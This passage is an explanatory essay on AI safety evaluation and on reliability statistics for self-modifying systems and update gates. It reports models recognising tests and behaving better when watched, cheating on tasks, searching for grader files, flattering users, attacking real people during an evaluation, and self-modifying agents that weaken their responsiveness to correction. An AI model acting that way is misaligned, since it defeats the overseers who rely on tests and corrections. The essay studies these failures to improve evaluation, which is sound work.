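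Anthropic used a narrower measure in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report released with the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviewed transcripts from automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant both that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

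AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% measure different things. If a model briefly considers whether it is being tested but then does what it would have done anyway, that would count towards AISI's figure but not Anthropic's.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A developer who counted only the written disclosures would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling, although the rate of correct identification had risen.

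This gap may widen as models learn to do more without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes another result from AISI's December study. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had got no further than problems of about six minutes. Recognising a contrived scenario is presumably easier than solving such problems. The study's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

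Evaluation awareness has risen quickly in models from more than one company. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in later experimental models, some of which searched their test environment for files with names like "grader.py". Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

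### What recognition implies about behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, just as some drivers are as careful after their driving test as they were during it. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

Several such experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Anthropic did a similar experiment on the internal activations of one Claude model, according to a system card quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov. Suppressing one internal signal associated with tests made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, though it still misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet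 4.5 did without suppression. The other signals Anthropic tried had much smaller effects.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which Claude Fable 5.2 worked on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. Adding only one sentence to the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, reduced this to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

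Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other traps, but it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that had an exploitable flaw. Its good record on the traps may therefore reflect its ability to spot them more than its honesty. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, it also applies to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

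OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. All six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. In both settings, an agent in the middle of a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect one made them substantially worse. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

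These results are compatible. A model that identifies a likely test may try to do what it predicts the test rewards, which can make it look safer or more dangerous depending on the prediction. In tests of misbehaviour, the rewarded behaviour is often easy to predict, so I expect the errors in those tests mostly to make models look safer than they are.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software that they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated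 that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test because the model thought that nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test can do the same in real use.

AISI's 96% would be less of a problem if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test just as often in real conversations, because its suspicion would then not distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's 43% is harder to dismiss because its definition includes an effect on a choice. But as cheema objects, the system card gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct the measured failure rate.

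### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

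The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

This failure wasn't rare, and more tests of the same kind would not have found it. None of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy. The live comparison used real traffic, so its inputs were realistic, but it judged the answers by users' reactions, and people often like flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A release test that relies on the same user approval the model was trained on will tend to miss this kind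 of failure.

OpenAI wrote that use had also changed, with people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery can do far more harm in a conversation about whether to stop taking medication than in a reply to a request for a recipe.

### Replaying real conversations

Testing a model on recorded conversations can come much closer to real use without exposing users to an untested model. In a method by Williams and colleagues, software picks real conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and looks for new ones. The developer uses the share of bad replies to forecast the failure rate after release, and can later check the forecast against the actual rate.

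They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of some type of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts on which earlier models had failed, was right in 7 of 13, which is close to chance. Replay's forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

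For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay came closer in only 11 of 20 categories, and it did no better overall on their main statistical measure. It did better among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight. That advantage is still useful for a gate, which is meant to detect when a candidate differs from the incumbent.

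The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. For these fairly common failures, running the model in a slightly different environment caused more error than the change in what users asked.

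Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made from recent traffic. Outside researchers who can't see a company's records could therefore make rough forecasts from old public chats.

Replay also gives the model few signs that it is being tested, because the prompts come from real users. The table shows three measures of evaluation awareness for GPT-5.2.

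| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Agents are harder to replay, because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original run. Letting an untested candidate act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had the original run, a copy of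 the code from that date, records of past tool responses, and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes replay among its methods, along with fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing. OpenAI describes replay as representative of problems above a certain frequency in current traffic, while targeted evaluations can test for problems that hardly ever occur in it.

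Recorded traffic also covers only past use, and may omit some of that. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, programmers' direct access and any conversation with an attached file, so its forecasts don't necessarily hold for those uses. Recordings include the attacks people tried on the old model, but not those they will invent for the new one. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. If the failure depends on an ability the old model lacked, the chance may be close to zero, because few users will have asked the old model for something it couldn't do.

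## How much earlier evidence still counts after a modification?

Suppose an AI system has handled 3 million random demands without a failure, which supports a claim that it fails less than once per million demands. It then rewrites one of its own tools. On the strictest view, the modified version is a new system with no record, so it must pass another 3 million tests without a failure before anyone can repeat the claim. If the system modified itself every day, it would need that many tests every day.

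The main reason for this view, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. It may remove a defect that hardly ever mattered and introduce one that causes constant failures. Even to claim that a program is as reliable after a fix as before, an assessor needs high confidence that the fix introduced no new defect. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to get that confidence is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

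The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts software's past good behaviour as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They think one could reasonably call this too harsh. A small change can make a program far less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much less that record is worth after the change.

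### A replacement thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, answer this with conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst that an assessor's stated beliefs allow. Their key assumption is a number c, the assessor's confidence before testing the candidate that

failure rate of candidate ≤ failure rate of incumbent.

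Regulators already make such judgements informally. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified c.

Suppose the incumbent is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and c is 90%. In the worst case, a candidate that is no worse is exactly as good as the incumbent, and a candidate that is worse fails every time. Its expected failure rate is then

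0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10.

A few tests remove most of this pessimism because a candidate that always fails would fail the first test. In the next example, the assessor is 99% confident that the incumbent fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and c is still 90%.

| Clean tests of the candidate | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

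The figure never falls below 0.001, however many more tests the candidate passes. The assessor has said only that the incumbent's failure rate is probably no higher than 0.001 and that the candidate's is probably no worse. Both statements are true if the two systems fail at that rate, so the most pessimistic prior gives no probability to a lower one.

To get below 0.001, the assessor has to make a stronger claim about the incumbent. If the assessor assigns a 50% probability to the incumbent being flawless, 10,000 clean tests reduce the candidate's figure to 0.000037. This works because a candidate that is no worse than a flawless incumbent must also be flawless. However, a 50% probability of being flawless is hard to defend for a learned model.

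Littlewood and colleagues prove that using one's beliefs about the incumbent as the prior for the candidate is optimistic, even if the candidate is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the incumbent's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000 and c is 100%. After 100,000 clean tests of the candidate, its worst-case expected failure rate is 0.000026, but this prior gives about 0.000009. Using the prior means assuming that if the incumbent is bad, the candidate is equally bad, which the tests soon rule out. The candidate might instead be somewhat better than a bad incumbent, failing rarely enough to pass the tests but still often enough to matter.

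### When a longer record counts for less

Salako and colleagues apply this reasoning to a self-driving car that moves to a new city, and the same mathematics covers a new version of the software. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car's rate of fatal accidents is at most one per 100 million miles. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets a stricter goal of one per 10 billion miles, both before and after the change, and 95% confident that the change makes it no worse. Their formula gives the following results.

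| Miles without a fatal accident before the change | Miles without one needed after it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

With 460 million miles from the old version, the new version needs to drive only about a fifth as many miles as it would with none. Beyond that point, a longer record from the old version raises the requirement. A car that only just met the goal would have had about ten fatal accidents in 100 billion miles, so a clean record of that length suggests that the old version was nearly flawless. But the assessor's stated assumptions still allow the new version to be bad when the old one was nearly flawless. To keep the requirement from rising, the assessor would need evidence that a change to a very good system is unlikely to produce a bad one.

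If the assessor is only 80% confident that the change makes the car no worse, the miles driven before the change don't reduce the amount of new testing required. Earlier evidence is therefore useful only with a strong, independent argument that the modified system is no worse.

Some modifications come with an argument for a high c. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can trigger a protective action. If the monitor works as intended, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, so c can be close to 100%. For an ordinary bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value, since fixes are more likely to help than to harm. A higher benchmark score only weakly supports a high c, because the new system can improve on average while failing more often in rare cases.

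### Proven in use

Engineers call software *proven in use* if the case for trusting it rests on its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that developers often just "put in the numbers" from their logs, which generally doesn't work. In their example, a client wants to run critical software on an operating system with about 100 million hours of use and no relevant failure. The standard requires far fewer hours, but the calculation is valid only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones. For an operating system, one input is the whole sequence of what it receives between starting up and shutting down, including the timing, and the same sequence is very unlikely to occur twice.

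Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the input distribution must be identical, not just similar. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The logs probably contain no examples of that combination. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail each time, even if every other input matches the logs. Assessors can also miss a dependence on something that nobody thought of as an input. One developer assured assessors that a program didn't use GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

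"Identical" is stricter than the mathematics requires. If the new combination makes up a share ε of use and everything else is unchanged, the old bound still holds once ε is added to it. But this requires an upper limit for ε, which can't be obtained from the logs. Littlewood helped write both this warning against treating old use as if it were new use and the 2020 method. The two are compatible because the method requires an explicit argument connecting old use to new use.

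Ladkin and Littlewood also require that the software's response depend only on its current input. Resetting the software between runs satisfies this condition. An agent that keeps notes or tools it has made from one job to the next doesn't satisfy it, so its jobs are not repeats of the same experiment.

The best-known failure of a proven-in-use argument occurred on Ariane 5, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. Littlewood and colleagues describe the mistake as a misplaced belief that the new rocket's conditions were no more demanding than the old one's. The fatal calculation was part of a function that served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. The official inquiry presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. Leaving a component unchanged therefore doesn't keep its earlier record valid if the system around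 it changes. In a self-modifying agent, a tool may stay the same while the model that calls it starts sending it different inputs.

### Small risks over many modifications

Even a c of 99.9% leaves a one-in-1,000 chance that the modification made things worse. Let q be the chance that a modification passes the gate with a grave defect. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of N modifications does so is

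1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Chance per modification (q) | Chance over 1,000 modifications |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this kind of reasoning to argue for proof over testing. In a 2013 paper, he and Marcello Herreshoff studied how a self-modifying agent could prove that a successor it builds is safe to run. They studied this partly because an agent that rewrites itself many times needs an extremely small chance of error at each step, and mathematical proof seemed the most promising way to achieve that.

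The argument depends heavily on the modifications being independent. Suppose instead that the gate either has a blind spot or doesn't, with a one-in-1,000 chance that it does. Each modification might then have the same q as before, but the chance of any grave defect in 1,000 modifications would be only about 0.1%, rather than 63%. The formula also includes defects that somebody later finds and removes, so it is most relevant to defects that do irreversible harm before anyone finds them, or that weaken the checks on later modifications.

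A good track record is not enough to show that q is small. Littlewood and Strigini treat the past successes of a development method much as they treat failure-free running. By that reasoning, a gate that has accepted 1,000 modifications safely has only about an even chance of accepting the next 1,000 safely. Even this assumes that someone could tell that the first 1,000 were safe. (A gate can also work to a risk budget, which limits the total chance of wrong acceptances over the whole series.)

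### Testing while the system keeps changing

Most defects are less serious, and testers can fix them as they appear. By the k/t law, a system's failure rate is about k/t after t tests with repairs. Suppose each update adds a new set of defects with the same k, and testers then run t tests on the whole system before the next update.

After N updates, the defects from the latest one have been through t tests, those from the one before have been through 2t, and the oldest have been through Nt. Adding up what remains of each set gives a failure rate of about

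(k/t)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

For 1,000 updates, the sum in brackets is about 7.5. The table shows three ways to use the same 100 million tests, with k = 1.

| Schedule | Final failure rate |
|---|---|
| One update, then all 100 million tests | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 updates, then all 100 million tests | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 updates, each followed by 100,000 tests | About 1 in 13,400 |

The system that stopped after one update fails about 7,500 times less often than the one that kept updating, because it has only one update's worth of defects and all of the tests targeted them. Saving the tests until the end also works better than spreading them out, but it would leave every version before then untested.

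Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 to the sum, but the sum never stops growing, so a system that keeps updating at a steady pace can't become more reliable through a steady amount of testing. After 1,000 updates, about 39% of the failure rate comes from the latest ten and only 9% from the oldest 500. Pausing updates to run another 100 million tests therefore cuts the failure rate about elevenfold.

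The failure-rate model is based on the assumption that an update adds defects without disturbing the rest of the system. This is plausible when the update adds a tool with a narrow job, but less so when it changes an AI model's weights. If every update retrains the whole AI model and replaces all its old defects with new ones, no defect goes through more than t tests. The failure rate then stays at K/t, where K is now calculated for the whole system instead of a single update. With K equal to 100 and t equal to 100,000, this is one in 1,000. Repairs can also go wrong. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large programs eventually stop improving, because a further fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

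### What self-modification has done to safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or workflow. Although nobody was trying to make the agents less safe, some became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and some created or reused tools with security holes. These problems affected agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were common enough to appear in ordinary tests, which is evidence that c is well below 100% for modifications made to improve performance. However, these results don't give a value of q for failures too rare to see.

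More experience doesn't reliably improve performance either. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own trials, notes that data the robots collect themselves often brings modest gains that level off and can reverse. A fix may also stop working when someone replaces the robot's gripper, even though the software is the same.

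A self-modifying system could also become harder to correct without this showing in tests of its current behaviour. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) considers a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections and can edit its own learning rule. If it gradually gives corrections less weight, it may keep performing well and passing its safety tests while the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Good results from today's version would then be poor evidence about later versions.

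Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing both how a candidate behaves and whether it can still learn from a batch of corrections. Their evidence is mainly theoretical, with a small synthetic experiment in which visible competence hardly changed while corrections became less effective. They don't show that this has happened in a deployed system. But their test would require fairly few resources, and an ordinary safety evaluation would not reveal the problem.

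### Testing the difference between versions

A gate can save a great deal of testing if it knows which demands a modification affects. Let δ be the share of demands that the change can affect, and r the candidate's failure rate on those demands. Everything else works as before, so

candidate's failure rate ≤ incumbent's failure rate + δr.

Suppose an agent rewrites a tool that it uses in one task out of 1,000, and the change must add no more than one failure per million tasks. The failure rate on tasks that use the tool can then be at most one in 1,000. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes 3,000 tests without a failure drawn from those tasks, instead of 3 million drawn from all tasks.

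Earlier evidence reduces the testing needed after a change only if developers know what the change affects. When Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug, they did not know which requests depended on the workaround. Retraining can affect every answer a model gives. If it does, δ is 1 and the earlier evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

For changes to weights, testers can instead exaggerate the difference between the versions. *Model diff amplification*, which Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced in August 2025, compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible next token, then pushes the output further in the direction of the change. If α sets the strength of the push, the new score for a token is

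log(candidate's probability) + α × [log(candidate's probability) − log(incumbent's probability)].

The software turns these scores back into probabilities and samples from them. Suppose an update doubles the probability of a harmful token from 0.1% to 0.2%. With α at 5, the doubling applies five more times and the probability rises to about 6%. The tester sees the failure much sooner, but at an exaggerated rate.

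Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate the real failure rate from the exaggerated one. They study models made safer by fine-tuning (further training), so they exaggerate failures by moving the model in the opposite direction, back through the original model and beyond it. In their main example, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens. It fails if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from each version typically contain no failures, which is too few to show whether the training helped.

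ALE first measures how far the output distribution moves as the push gets stronger, which takes no grading. It uses this to choose a strength at which failures should be common but not yet close to their maximum. In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at that strength. For each failed output, ALE calculates how quickly its probability changes with the strength of the push. The average of these rates is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. A single graded batch therefore gives both a point and a slope, and ALE extends a straight line from that point to estimate the failure rates of both versions. The earlier method of Pernice and Aranguri needed graded samples at several strengths to fit such a line.

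Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. The worst underestimate was about an eighth of the counted rate, and the worst overestimate was about five times the counted rate. Importance sampling on the same outputs was more accurate when the amplified model produced the same kinds of faulty program as the real one, but it could be far off otherwise. In one case its estimate was about 1/77 of the direct count, while ALE's was 31% too high.

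All the tests used Qwen3-8B on short coding tasks with fixed prompts. The method requires token probabilities from both versions, a failure defined in advance, and a change that makes that failure more or less likely. It also assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line beyond the measured range. An error of up to threefold is small compared with the uncertainty that remains after a short record with no failures, but a gate that has to detect a doubling of the failure rate would need a more precise method.

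## Can statistical acceptance tests keep a long series of modifications safe?

The US Food and Drug Administration has faced a version of this problem with medical AI software, which it has traditionally approved only in a "locked" form, with a new review for every later change. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update approved software under rules agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how a diagnostic program would fare under several such rules.

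One rule, called Reset, compares each update's sensitivity (the share of ill patients the program detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) with those of the most recently approved version. An update passes if a statistical test shows that neither measure has fallen by more than 5 percentage points and at least one has risen. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update meets the standard, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

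The simulated manufacturer proposed 200 updates of this kind. Reset approved about nine of them on average, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It also occurs in drug trials when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. A stricter rule compared each update with every version approved so far and limited the expected number of errors. It approved about one update and kept both measures at about 0.78.

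Feng and colleagues designed this series of proposals to cause a decline. When the proposals alternated between periods of improvement and deterioration, Reset did as well as the stricter rule. The danger is greatest when most candidates are slightly worse than the incumbent, which is plausible for a well-tuned system.

### Noise and reused tests

Many self-improving systems use a *greedy gate*, which is simpler than Reset and accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a fixed set of tests. It makes mistakes partly because scores are noisy. Suppose the incumbent solves half of all tasks, and the gate compares it with a candidate on 200 tasks. If their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A candidate that is really 2 points worse will score higher about a third of the time.

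Reusing the tests causes a second problem. If 100 equally good candidates take the same 200-task test, the best score will be about 9 points above their true ability, just by luck. A system that keeps whatever scores best will accumulate changes that happen to suit those 200 tasks. This is one reason the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks that had guided the search. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that such selection can also make an agent forget, losing abilities it used to have. (A *harness* is everything around a model that makes it an agent, such as its prompts, tools and code.)

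In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let agents modify their own harnesses for 30 rounds on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. On average, 45.59% of the updates that a greedy gate accepted were not improvements.

### A budget for wrong acceptances

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machines framework addresses both problems. Developers may use any data to build and screen a candidate, but the gate compares the frozen candidate with the current version on newly drawn tests, which the candidate can't have adapted to.

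Each test also has its own limit on errors. For the kth candidate tested, the chance of accepting it if it is no better than the incumbent must be at most α_k. Let δ be the risk budget for the whole series. One way to divide it is

α_k = δ/[k(k+1)].

The proof that the series stays within budget takes two lines:

P(at least one wrong acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

= δ[(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = δ.

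The first line holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The second holds because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so everything in the sum cancels except the 1. The series can be endless and the tests don't have to be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

Wu and colleagues' main test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on each comparison, gaining if the candidate does better and losing if it does worse. The gate accepts the candidate if the total reaches 1/α_k. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the total ever gets that high is at most α_k. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this one stays valid if the tester checks the results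 repeatedly and stops early. With a 5% budget, the total must reach 40 for the first candidate and 2,200 for the tenth.

In one experiment, a program for estimating integrals changed how finely it divided each curve. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds each. With screening alone, which accepted any candidate that came out ahead over eight comparisons, 76.5% of the series included at least one bad acceptance. With the risk budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this method used 8.9 times as many evaluations.

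This experiment is good evidence that confirming candidates on fresh tests helps, but not that the budget does. A gate that gave every candidate the same 5% limit also accepted no bad candidates, and it used fewer evaluations. When Wu and colleagues tightened the accuracy requirement, even screening alone made no errors.

A second set of simulations did show a difference. With the budget, 0.15–0.20% of series contained a wrong acceptance, compared with 3.35–3.95% when each test had a 5% limit. However, nearly all of the extra errors were acceptances of changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gains were small, the system with the budget achieved only about a quarter as much total improvement as the system without it.

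### How caution slows improvement

A test's *power* is its chance of accepting a candidate that really is better. Wu and colleagues calculated it for a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent and loses 45%, an average gain of 0.1 per comparison. With at most 512 comparisons, their test has a 28.7% chance of accepting this candidate at the ordinary 5% level. By the tenth test in a series with a 5% budget, the chance falls to 4.6%. A better test would raise it, but to no more than 14.6% with the same limit on comparisons.

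Feng and colleagues had run into the same problem, which statisticians call *alpha-death*. They avoided it by limiting errors within a moving window of recent updates instead of over the whole series, so the total number of errors can keep growing. They concluded that automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggested a comprehensive expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

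A tester can also keep the power up by running more comparisons. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test, in which the tester fixes the number of comparisons in advance. If μ is the candidate's true average gain and b is the acceptable chance of missing it, the test is large enough when

n > (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/b)]².

The table applies this to the candidate above, with a 5% budget and a 90% chance of acceptance.

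| Position in the series | Allowed chance of error | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 2,360 |
| 10th | 1 in 2,200 | 3,680 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 20 million | 6,310 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 20 trillion | 9,950 |

The millionth candidate needs only about four times as many comparisons as the first, because n depends on the logarithm of α_k. The size of the gain matters far more, since a candidate with a tenth of the gain needs 100 times as many comparisons. Gains are likely to shrink as a system gets closer to the best possible score.

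### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

An acceptance test with a weaker guarantee can accept more improvements. *PACE* (2026) describes a gate that limits the chance of error for each candidate but not for the whole series. With a 5% limit, 1,000 useless candidates could produce about 50 wrong acceptances. *PACE* reports that one method of correcting for these accumulated errors was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

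Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, limits the expected *share* of accepted updates that are bad. Each acceptance allows slightly more risk later, so the gate does not have to keep getting stricter. A language model reads each proposed update and sets how much of the remaining risk allowance to use in testing it. Poor allocation may cause the system to miss improvements, but the limit still holds.

The table shows Gao and colleagues' results, averaged over three benchmarks and two models. They tried two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine gate, with different statistical tests.

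| Gate | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine gates accepted almost nothing, which is unsurprising with only 200 validation tasks. By the formula above, the first candidate must gain about 34 points to have a 90% chance of acceptance with 200 comparisons.

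The greedy gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST even though nearly half of its acceptances were bad, because it accepted enough good updates to make up for most of the damage. A greedy gate may therefore be tolerable if only the final average matters, but it is much less suitable if a single bad version can do lasting harm.

TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than its results. The guarantee counts an update as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 points, and it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to be bad on average. Ten updates could each lower the true score by 9 points without breaking the guarantee. Since TRUST compares each candidate only with the incumbent, the same gradual decline as with Reset is possible, although it didn't happen in the experiments.

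The guarantee also assumes that TRUST corrects enough for reusing tests. TRUST draws repeatedly from the same 200 tasks and applies a stricter standard to candidates when it reuses a task. Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating how large this correction must be. On one benchmark, 23% of the updates accepted without the correction were not improvements, compared with 10% at the default setting and none at three times that setting.

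### An impossibility argument

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a large class of gates can't stay both safe and useful forever. At step n, let u_n be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe modification and s_n the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

- The sum of all the u_n must be finite, which keeps the total risk bounded.
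- The sum of all the s_n must be infinite, which means the system never stops improving.

The gate sees only some features of each candidate, and safe and unsafe candidates can look alike. If it accepts every candidate with certain features, it will therefore accept some unsafe ones too. Scrivens expresses this as an inequality that holds at every step,

s_n ≤ C × u_n^β,

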